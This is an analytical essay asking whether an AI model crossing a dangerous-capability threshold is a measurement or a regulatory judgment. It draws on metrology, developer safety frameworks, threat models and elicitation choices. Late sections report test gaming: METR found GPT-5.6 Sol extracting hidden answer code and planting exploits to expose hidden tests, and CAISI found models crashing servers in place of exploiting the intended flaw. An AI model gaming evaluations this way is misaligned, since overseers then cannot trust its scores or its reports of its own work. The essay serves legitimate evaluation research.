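# Whether a dangerous capability crossing is a measurement or a regulatory judgment

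## What a capability threshold is, and two ways to understand crossing one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a government holds that an AI model needs stronger safeguards or restrictions. Such abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into well-defended computer networks. A determination is a formal statement, by a developer or an authority, that a particular model has or has not crossed a threshold. One can understand that statement as a laboratory result, which any competent tester should be able to reproduce, or as something closer to a licensing decision, in which a body weighs incomplete evidence and is accountable for the outcome.

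The arrangement that the United States adopted in June 2026 has features of both a measurement and a regulatory judgment. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires three departments to build a classified benchmarking process (in effect, a set of secret standard tests). They must use it to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order then assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA). The use of benchmarks suggests that the decision depends on more than the Director's opinion, but a pure measurement would not need an official to decide the result.

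### Thresholds, evaluations and threat models

Aviation regulators can state the tolerable risk directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site about discussions at the AI Action Summit, cites that figure to caution against the analogy, because participants saw how hard it would be to set a similar limit for AI. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, attributes the difficulty to scarce historical data, possible failures of kinds that nobody has seen, and interactions between technology and society that are hard to model. The workaround is to set thresholds on capabilities, which people can test, instead of on the harm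 they fear. A paper also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes capability thresholds as capabilities beyond which people deem a system to pose too much risk, and calls a threshold on the risk itself the more direct approach.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, for example, has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a Critical one could open unprecedented new pathways. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone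 with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A threshold like this rests on a threat model, a set of assumptions about who would use a model to cause harm, by what steps, with what other resources and on what scale. Developers borrowed threat modeling from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Analysts consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study how people misused comparable technologies, then map the steps from the model to the harm. OpenAI's High threshold is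 based on a threat model with an amateur and a known agent. A threat model with skilled scientists and a novel weapon would lead to a different threshold, and a model could cross one threshold while staying well short of the other.

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model can do, such as exam questions, practice networks for it to attack, or a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task with its help. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training, repeated attempts and computing power. A model that fails a task on one plain request may succeed on its fiftieth attempt with the right software. An evaluation score therefore depends on how much elicitation was used, and a report that omits this is incomplete.

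Crossing a capability threshold does not by itself determine whether a developer may release the model. The Frontier Model Forum separates thresholds for dangerous abilities from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which also depend on how well the safeguards work and how resilient society is.

### Setting a threshold and applying it

Setting a capability threshold means deciding, before any particular model arrives, how much ability is too much. Applying it means deciding later whether a particular model has that much. People use the word "determine" for both acts, and the executive order shows how easily the two are confused. Its sentence about the NSA Director directly follows the clause on setting the threshold, so on its face it concerns setting. A separate clause, which concerns applying, lets developers ask "the Federal Government", with no official named, whether a model under development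 meets the designation. American law firms have read the text differently. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) describes the benchmarking process as the means of setting the threshold, while Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) says the Director ultimately makes the designations.

The difference matters because almost nobody disputes that setting a threshold involves values. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the models, concedes that the public as well as technical experts should discuss what level of risk is acceptable and how much weight to give to benefits. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, August 2025) found it still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. But none of this shows that a crossing is a matter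 of judgment. Legislators chose the alcohol limit for drivers, but a blood test measures whether a driver has exceeded it.

Setting a threshold stays separate from applying it only if the people who set it define it fully. If they write only "meaningful assistance", whoever tests the model has to finish setting the threshold by deciding how much assistance is meaningful, while looking at a particular model and perhaps facing a launch date.

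### Crossing as a measurement

Metrology, the science of measurement, has settled terms for what the laboratory reading would require. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (OIML edition, 2012) defines measurement as a process of obtaining, by experiment, one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. Eight international bodies approved the text.

A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. "The length of a steel rod" does not fully specify one, because steel expands as it warms. In the vocabulary's example, the measurand is the rod's length at 20 °C, but the rod sits in surroundings at 23 °C. Ordinary steel grows by about 12 parts in a million per degree, so a one-metre rod is about 0.036 mm longer in that room than at 20 °C (12 × 10⁻⁶ × 3 × 1000 mm), and the tester has to correct for the difference. If the definition had not specified a temperature,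 both lengths would be correct. OIML calls the spread that an incomplete definition leaves "definitional uncertainty", and no instrument can reduce the uncertainty of a measurement below it.

Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the quantity being measured after the test. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when the place, the operator and the measuring system all change. Traceability means that a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links the result to a reference. For example, a workshop's micrometer is calibrated against a reference bar, the bar against a national standard, and the standard against the definition of the metre. Each calibration in the chain contributes to the uncertainty.

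Together these give a rule for deciding whether two testers agree. Suppose one laboratory reports 1000.012 mm for the rod at 20 °C, with a standard uncertainty (the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation) of 0.004 mm, and another reports 1000.020 mm with 0.003 mm. If they worked independently, the standard uncertainty of the 0.008 mm difference is √(0.004² + 0.003²) = 0.005 mm, so the difference is 1.6 times its uncertainty. With a cut-off of two, a common choice, the results are compatible. Now suppose the second laboratory forgot the temperature correction and reported 1000.056 mm. The difference is then 8.8 times its uncertainty, which means that either a laboratory measured incorrectly (which includes claiming too small an uncertainty) or the quantity changed between the two measurements.

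For the crossing of a capability threshold to count as a measurement, four things would have to be true:

1. The threshold names a quantity, with enough of its conditions written down that two teams would set out to measure the same one.
2. The teams share a method, including the amount of elicitation, and some reference that ties one team's scores to another's.
3. Independent testers agree to within their uncertainties.
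4. They state those uncertainties.

This standard is easier to meet than the steel rod suggests. The vocabulary includes ordinal quantities, which are defined by a conventional procedure and can be ranked but not added or subtracted, such as the octane number of petrol or a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. If a pain rating qualifies, then a model's success rate on a fixed set of intrusion tasks, with fixed tools and a fixed budget, surely does too. But the quantity being measured is then the success rate. OpenAI's biological threshold concerns what novices could do in the world, and the claim that a success rate indicates this needs its own evidence.

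OIML's vocabulary classes a yes-or-no finding such as "crossed" as verification rather than measurement, because the finding has no magnitude. Verification means providing objective evidence that an item fulfils specified requirements, taking uncertainty into account where it applies. The measurement reading therefore needs a measured value, a requirement stated beforehand and a rule for close cases, so that the person who announces the verdict has nothing left to decide. OpenAI's rules partly fit this reading. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company counts a capability as risk-relevant only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the danger is measurable.

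### Crossing as a judgment

A licensing decision works differently. A medicines regulator deciding whether to approve a drug considers clinical trials, inspection reports, expert advice and the applicant's arguments, and no formula turns these into an answer. The law sets a broad standard, typically something like requiring that the benefits outweigh the risks. The regulator applies that standard to the evidence and gives reasons, and an applicant who is refused can usually appeal. Another regulator might have decided otherwise, but that wouldn't show that the first one made a mistake. People judge the decision by whether the regulator had the authority to make it, considered the right things and can defend the result.

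On this reading, "meaningful assistance" is a legal standard like "reasonable care", not a badly specified quantity to be measured. Its looseness is useful because whoever drafted the phrase could not foresee every form the assistance might take.

In August 2026, OpenAI combined test results for its model GPT-6 Astra with expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. This conclusion resembles a judgment of this kind, but the use of experts does not by itself make it one, because metrologists rely on experts too. In the vocabulary, a Type B evaluation covers any component of uncertainty assessed by means other than statistical analysis of the measured values, including limits deduced from experience. An expert may therefore be doing metrology when estimating how far a test understates a model's ability, but not when saying how much help to an attacker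 is tolerable.

Better evidence for the judgment reading would be a case in which competent bodies reach different verdicts from the same data, for reasons that each can defend. For example, they might differ in how they weigh the harm from clearing a dangerous model against the losses from restricting a harmless one. The reasons matter because many disagreements are only differences of definition. The Frontier Model Forum reported that in mid-2025 Anthropic made its initial risk assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including rival frontier models, did not already allow. Two testers using these different baselines could find a large effect and a small one in the same model, and both be right. As with the rod at 20 °C and at 23 °C, a defender of the measurement reading can accept both results without conceding anything.

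The American order fits neither reading well. Its test is classified, so outsiders cannot repeat it, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

### A chain with measured and judged links

The third position is that some steps in a determination may be measurements and others judgments. The steps are choosing a harm and a threat model, writing a threshold, building an evaluation, deciding how hard to try to elicit the model's capabilities, running the tests, dealing with the uncertainty and announcing a verdict. Two teams could agree that a model completed 60% of a set of intrusion tasks and still disagree about whether that makes it a threat to a hospital network.

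The view that a crossing mixes measurement and judgment is almost trivial when put this loosely, because any decision that uses data mixes the two. It becomes a substantive claim if one can identify which link a disagreement comes from, and if the measured links constrain the verdict. If a determined official could declare the model over or under the threshold given any plausible set of scores, the measurements would not constrain the verdict, and the judgment reading would be correct.

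The position could also turn into the view that a crossing is a measurement. Engineers agreed to specify lengths at 20 °C, and a length is still measured even though the reference temperature is a convention. If testers could likewise fix the baseline, the elicitation budget and the rule for borderline results before they saw the model, these would still be choices, but everyone would make the same ones, and a determination would be a measurement under agreed conventions. The main thing separating the three positions in practice is probably how many of the links that rely on judgment can be settled by convention in this way.

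Agreement between testers needs as much care to interpret as disagreement. Any two testers will agree that a chatbot from 2020 could not bring down a power grid, so only results on models near a threshold help decide between the two positions. Testers who share a question set, or who depend on the same access from the same developer, will also tend to agree more closely than independent testers would. In metrology, when the errors in two measurements rise and fall together, the uncertainty of the difference shrinks, and a small gap between the results is weaker evidence that either is right.

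Each link therefore raises the same questions. Would a second competent team, given the written definition and the same data, have done the same thing? If not, could a convention fixed beforehand have made the two teams agree, or would they still differ for reasons both could defend? These questions arise as soon as someone chooses the harm, because nobody can test for catastrophe directly and evaluators have to test for something else instead.

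## Turning a feared harm into something that can be tested

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, leading AI developers typically ask in their frameworks, with slight variations, whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Before anyone can test this, they have to decide who these people are, what they would use without the model, which steps hold them back, how much harm counts, and which harmless task can stand in for making a weapon.

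Developers settle some of this in writing and leave the rest open. The table below gives the wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the Frontier Model Forum recorded it in May 2025. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The Anthropic entries come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. CB-1 and CB-2 are short names for Anthropic's thresholds on non-novel and novel chemical and biological weapons.

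| Threshold | Who uses the model | Compared with | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Not stated | A highly dangerous novel threat, or the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel one |
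| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Designing and deploying a novel weapon that would otherwise take one of a few hundred leading specialists |
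| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | A low-resourced actor | Not stated | A substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event |

### The actor and the baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic define their low-skilled actor by training, while Google DeepMind defines its own by resources, so a biology graduate with no money meets all three definitions and a rich group with no technical training meets none.

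Testers can recruit science graduates and measure how much a model helps them. But these trials don't show how many such people want to attack anyone, or whether those who do would keep at it for a year. Anthropic says it focuses on teams that would be realistic as real-world threat actors. That is a factual claim, but it is hard to check because such people are rare and hide. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly because what a frontier model can do depends on its prompts, tools and surrounding systems. Even with perfect intelligence about attackers, someone would still have to decide how much weight to give an unlikely group that could do enormous damage. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus only on the importance of low-skilled actors, though several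 firms also watch for help to people with doctorates.

The choice of baseline is harder, because it changes what is being measured. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses, shows how dangerous models have become in total. A moving one, such as Amazon's "other publicly available research or tools", shows how much danger this particular model adds, called its marginal risk. Suppose that each year's best model raises novices' success rate at some task by five percentage points over the year before. A moving baseline would never show a gain of more than five points, even though novices' success rate would have risen by 30 points after six years. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that such marginal comparisons can gradually normalize intolerable risk. The Forum shares this concern, but it also thinks a fixed year may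 prove too inflexible as the world changes, and it calls the right baseline an open question.

An experiment can measure the gap between people who have the model and people who have a stated alternative, but it can't show which alternative is fair. A fixed baseline also gets harder to reproduce every year. Testers in 2026 who use a 2021 baseline have to find participants who can work as if it were 2021, even though AI has since changed search engines and people's habits.

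The Forum's May 2025 list includes an older Anthropic threshold for low-skilled actors. Under it, assessors compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023, and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year. The 2026 entry for CB-1 omits both the comparison and the time limit. But Anthropic now requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, whenever an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This requirement suggests that Anthropic doesn't think a test alone can settle the matter.

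### The steps and the size of the harm

Making a weapon takes several steps, and help matters most at the step where the actor would otherwise fail. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers test for help at each bottleneck separately: generating and assessing ideas, acquiring materials and equipment, designing and formulating the weapon, and releasing it. It also suggests testing for the capability to do autonomous research and development.

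Testers can study most of these steps with harmless substitutes. Establishing which step is the real obstacle is much harder, because few people have tried and nobody can ethically run the whole sequence. The Forum concedes that information alone may not be enough for an attacker who lacks a laboratory or dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the shared threshold mainly to decide when to assess further or add safeguards. It also says the field does not yet know which combination of evidence shows a crossing.

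A model crosses CB-2 by substituting for "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to novel weapons, so the definition includes a claim about what the main barrier is. If that barrier turned out to be equipment, a model could do everything a leading specialist does and still bring few teams closer to a weapon. It isn't obvious whether Anthropic should then call the threshold crossed.

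Companies differ even more on the size of the harm. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, while xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would exceed xAI's figure but fall short of OpenAI's and far short of Anthropic's. Epidemiologists can estimate very roughly how many people a given agent would harm, but they have no special authority on how many deaths are too many.

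### The test that stands in for the weapon

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed how to establish it for traits such as anxiety that no one can observe directly. A tester can sometimes check a test against the outcome it is supposed to predict, as when an insurer compares driving-test results with accident records. When no such outcome is available, Cronbach and Meehl proposed working out what else should be true if the test measured the trait, and then checking whether it is true.

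Evaluators of dangerous capabilities hope never to observe the outcome they are trying to predict, but they can check intermediate predictions. If a written exam on laboratory methods tracks danger, novices who use a higher-scoring model should do better at a harmless laboratory task, which a trial in a real laboratory can test. If the novices do no better, the exam loses much of its value as a sign of danger. Better performance would support the exam but leave the step from the harmless task to a weapon untested.

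Samuel Messick, another psychologist, described two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of what matters, or its scores can vary for irrelevant reasons. A written exam leaves out manual skill, so a model might score very well and still be little use to someone with poor lab technique. Scores vary for irrelevant reasons when a model has seen the questions in training, or when it refuses to answer and the grader counts the refusal as ignorance. Tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger. In cybersecurity, Jackson and colleagues think tests often underestimate what determined attackers could do by combining a model with tools they already have.

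Different tests suit different links. The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for testing whether a model can do biological research by itself, expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw out harmful help) for testing how well it generates or assesses ideas, and uplift studies for measuring how much it helps non-experts. It advises developers to base decisions on the cumulative evidence because a single evaluation is unlikely to be unequivocal. That is sensible, but someone still has to decide how to weigh a strong exam score against a weak laboratory result.

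### How much is "significant"

Even with a perfectly valid test, testers would still have to know how much help is significant. All the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum compared qualify the help with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum, which is the developers' own body, concedes against its interest that developers must therefore judge what level is acceptable, and that this subjectivity may make it difficult to compare one organization's results with another's.

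A better test can't resolve uncertainty about what a threshold means, just as a better ruler can't settle a rod's length when nobody has specified the temperature. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an unusually clear example. An early 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) later explained that people could have read this as doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and that it had meant the former. The policy now includes a worked example in which a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate means getting two such years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81.

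On the reading that Anthropic rejected, the year's gain is 3 × 9 = 27, under the generous assumption that doubling researchers' productivity doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and leaves the supply of computing power unchanged. A model that brought a 27-fold gain would have crossed the threshold on that reading and fallen well short of it on the one Anthropic kept. More careful measurement could not have removed this ambiguity, which Anthropic removed by editing a sentence.

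Few developers have set quantitative thresholds for risk indicators. In a December 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored eight at 10% or less on this criterion, where 10% means that a framework barely acknowledges it. OpenAI was a partial exception, with a threshold for AI self-improvement that requires a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024. The scores reflect written commitments rather than practice, and Anthropic's is based on version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

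Jackson and colleagues found a few numerical thresholds for cyber capabilities. Magic, a smaller developer, uses a tenfold cut in the cost to an expert attacker of finding new zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta refers to vulnerabilities that would take human expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity on key tasks. The company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

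A numerical threshold is also less precise than it appears. To apply Magic's tenfold rule, a tester needs to know what finding a zero-day costs today, for which attacker and in which software. If those costs vary tenfold between attackers or between pieces of software, the threshold is hardly more precise than the word "significant".

### The same scores under two threat models

An invented example shows how much the threat model matters. Suppose an uplift study finds, and nobody disputes, that people complete the production stage of a harmless stand-in task 10% of the time without the model and 40% of the time with it. Suppose also that a developer has decided in advance that a model crosses its threshold if it raises an attacker's overall chance of success by more than one percentage point per attempt. An attacker has to obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, so the overall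 chance is the product of the chances at the three steps.

| Threat model | Materials | Release | Overall chance without the model | Overall chance with the model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice without a laboratory | 2% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.06 points |
| Small group with a laboratory and a supplier | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | 10% | 7.5 points |

The same test scores put the model above the threshold if the developer has the small group in mind, and far below that same threshold if the developer has the lone novice in mind.

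The verdict also depends on other choices. The model quadruples the chance of success in both rows, so a threshold of "three times as likely" would count both as crossings. If there were 200 lone novices for every equipped group, each making one attempt, the novices would account for more of the added danger, with 0.12 extra successful attacks compared with the group's 0.075. All of these inputs except the form of the threshold are facts about the world. But hardly anyone has evidence on the share of would-be attackers who can obtain materials, and two careful analysts could put it at 2% and 20% without either being able to point to an error in the other's work.

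### A value judgment inside an empirical claim

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls claims that combine facts and values in this way "mixed." A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. For example, researchers can test against data whether unemployment lowers well-being, but defining well-being requires some view of what makes a life go well.

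"This model has a dangerous capability" appears to be a mixed claim, one that is empirical but also presupposes a value. It is empirical because it implies that access to the model would cause more people to succeed at something harmful. The value is less obvious, because "significant help" might just be vague, as "tall" is. But a clothing company can define "tall" as whatever height suits its stock, while a developer choosing between a 10-point and a 30-point rise in novices' success has to make a value judgment about how bad the attack would be and what people lose if it restricts a useful model.

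Some thresholds mix measurement with judgment more than others. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, as Jackson and colleagues reproduce it, includes a model that can find and develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. "Many" and "hardened" are loose, but a security engineer could replace them with a list of systems. Google DeepMind's cyber level, in version 3.0 of its framework, requires "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale. To complete that definition, an engineer would first have to decide how much expected harm is acceptable.

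Alexandrova accepts mixed claims as part of science. She argues that researchers can keep them objective by stating their value assumptions openly, checking whether anyone disputes those assumptions, and consulting the people affected. If she is right, finding a value assumption in the definition of "dangerous capability" does not show that a crossing is a regulator's judgment, only that someone has to answer for the definition.

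### Fixing the definition first

Defenders of the measurement view can use a distinction Ernest Nagel drew in *The Structure of Science* (1961) between judgments that appraise something as good or bad and judgments that characterize it by estimating how far it has some property. His example was anaemia. Doctors care about anaemia because it is bad for people, but once they have agreed on a normal range for red blood cells, a technician can report that a patient is anaemic without judging whether anaemia is bad. Legal limits, such as those for alcohol in drivers' blood or lead in drinking water, work the same way.

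A developer could make a feared harm testable by stating in advance what result counts as a crossing. For example, a model might cross if the share of biology graduates without laboratory experience who complete a named set of tasks within eight weeks is 20 percentage points higher with the model than with internet search and no AI. Reasonable people would argue about the 20 points and the eight weeks. Once the developer had made that value judgment, two teams testing the model would be trying to measure the same quantity.

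This reply seems right about lead, and it refutes the simple argument that a value in the definition makes every application a value judgment. But it works partly because lead stays equally poisonous whatever else changes. The link between a fixed set of tasks and an attack is less stable. Suppliers may start to screen their customers better, other developers may release free models, and defenders may patch the software that the test relied on. Jackson and colleagues observe that the same capability can be manageable in one context and intolerable in another, depending on the mitigations and threats around it. Few developers plan for such changes. Stelling and colleagues scored ten of the twelve frameworks at 10% or less for monitoring changes in risk outside the model, such as what attackers can do.

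So developers have to revise their definitions. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Not all of them changed the thresholds, but in the May version Anthropic revised the one for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Metrologists also revise definitions, but when they redefined the metre in 1983, they chose the new definition so that existing lengths would stay the same. A developer that revises a threshold because the threat has changed may well intend to move it, so each revision of that kind means making the value judgment again.

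The measurement reply therefore holds between revisions, provided that the developer fixes the definition before it sees the model's results. Current policies don't fully meet that condition. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. It also admits that this flexibility means one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

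### Risk thresholds and earlier warnings

One way to handle changing conditions is to fix the tolerable risk and let the capability threshold move. Koessler and colleagues describe a possible limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. When defenses improve or attackers multiply, analysts recalculate how much capability would breach that limit. The value judgment about tolerable risk stays fixed and public while the factual estimate changes.

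Nobody can estimate the risk reliably, as Koessler and colleagues accept. They add that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Even industries with far better data leave some room for judgment. In the British nuclear rules that they cite, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Regulators have to use judgment when the risk falls between those limits.

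Jackson and colleagues propose to improve the estimates with Bayesian networks. In these diagrams, each node is an uncertain quantity with probabilities attached, and each arrow shows one quantity influencing another, so new evidence about one node updates the rest. In the invented example above, materials, production and release would each be a node. Test results would inform the production node. Experts would fill in much of the rest, and the network would treat each opinion as a small set of data, weighted by the expert's confidence. Expert opinion would still not be a measurement, and a precise-looking output could hide how much of it is guesswork. But two teams with different verdicts could see that they disagree only about, say, the 2% for materials.

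Intermediate warning levels are triggers that a model reaches before the main threshold. They are set on quantities that testers can collect, such as how long novices take over one difficult step or how often an expert has to correct them. To show that a model has crossed CB-2, an assessor needs evidence for every stage from design to dissemination, so doubt about one stage is enough to argue that it has not. An honest assessor will therefore lean towards "not crossed" while any stage remains untested, and some stages may never be tested for ethical reasons. A trigger set on a single stage avoids this bias because it does not require evidence about the others.

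The Frontier Model Forum notes that several developers' frameworks already have tiers that prompt safeguards well before risk becomes intolerable, and Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below its existing one for automated research. Someone still has to choose the steps and the numbers, and triggers set low enough to be useful will sometimes go off for harmless models. But less depends on each choice, and two laboratories could come much closer to agreeing on what to measure. They might still get different results. If one gives its novices a model with better tools and more computing time, those novices will probably need fewer corrections.

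## Choosing how hard to draw out a model's abilities

Two teams that agree on a threat model and give the same model the same tasks can still report very different scores, because each has to decide how to run the test. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), testers who neglect elicitation risk significantly misestimating what a model can do. The network brings together public testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

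Testers make at least nine choices that can move a score:

| Choice | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Clearer instructions, or a format that suits the model, can turn failures into successes |
| Tools | A model that can run code or search the internet may solve tasks it would otherwise fail, but it may also find the answers online |
| Agent software | The program that connects the model to the test environment controls how much of its earlier work it can see |
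| Further training | Practice on similar tasks can bring out abilities that prompts miss, and can also add new ones |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give more chances of at least one success |
| Computing budget | Longer reasoning generally helps, though how much depends on the subject |
| Safety filters | A grader may count a refusal as a failure even if the model could have done the task |
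| Required success rate | A model can handle longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time |
| Treatment of cheating | A success through a loophole can count as a success, a failure or nothing |

Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of independent attempts at a task, and a tester gives it five attempts. Its average score is 30%, but its chance of passing is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵) if one success is enough and 16% if it needs at least three.

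Real attempts are less independent than this. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research nonprofit METR, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 did when working alone on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would probably help most with the tasks that had mixed results.

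Whether to switch off the safety filters depends on the threat model. A criminal using the public product has to get past them, but a spy agency that steals the model may be able to remove them. NAAIMES asks testers to record which setting they used and to justify it.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the prompts may work only on those questions. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests setting aside 20–30% of the questions until the adjustments are finished.

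### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes over each task, usually by paying people to do it, and then runs the model six times on each one. It fits a curve for the model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The parameter β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon and ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, both show how much a score can depend on the method, though neither is a test of dangerous capabilities.

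In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table applies an invented threshold of 40 hours.

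| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The same model, with the same recorded runs, crosses the threshold under two of the three conventions. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

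The conventions suit different questions. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved by permitted means, but underestimates its ability if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for answers it may have copied, and most real work has no answer key to copy from. Discarding the runs assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated resemble the others. In this case, it also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

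Testers also influence cheating. METR believes the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories that both count cheating as failure could therefore get different time horizons if only one clearly forbade the loophole.

Even so, METR did not believe that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The time horizon did little to constrain this verdict, which METR based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference seems reasonable, but another competent team might have trusted OpenAI's scores less.

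A shared rule for cheating would help, though the right rule depends on the harm in question. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI testing office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In late 2025, CAISI staff members Hamin and Edelman searched its old test records for cheating. In at least 4.8% of the records from one set of tasks about known software flaws, a model succeeded by crashing the target server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the flaw.

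Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice. Crashing the server is cheating if the testers want to measure skill at exploiting a particular flaw, but it is close to the harm itself if they're worried about criminals who shut down hospital networks.

### Test software and success rates

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with the Standard test software and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The Standard software gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, which lets a model carry its own notes forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

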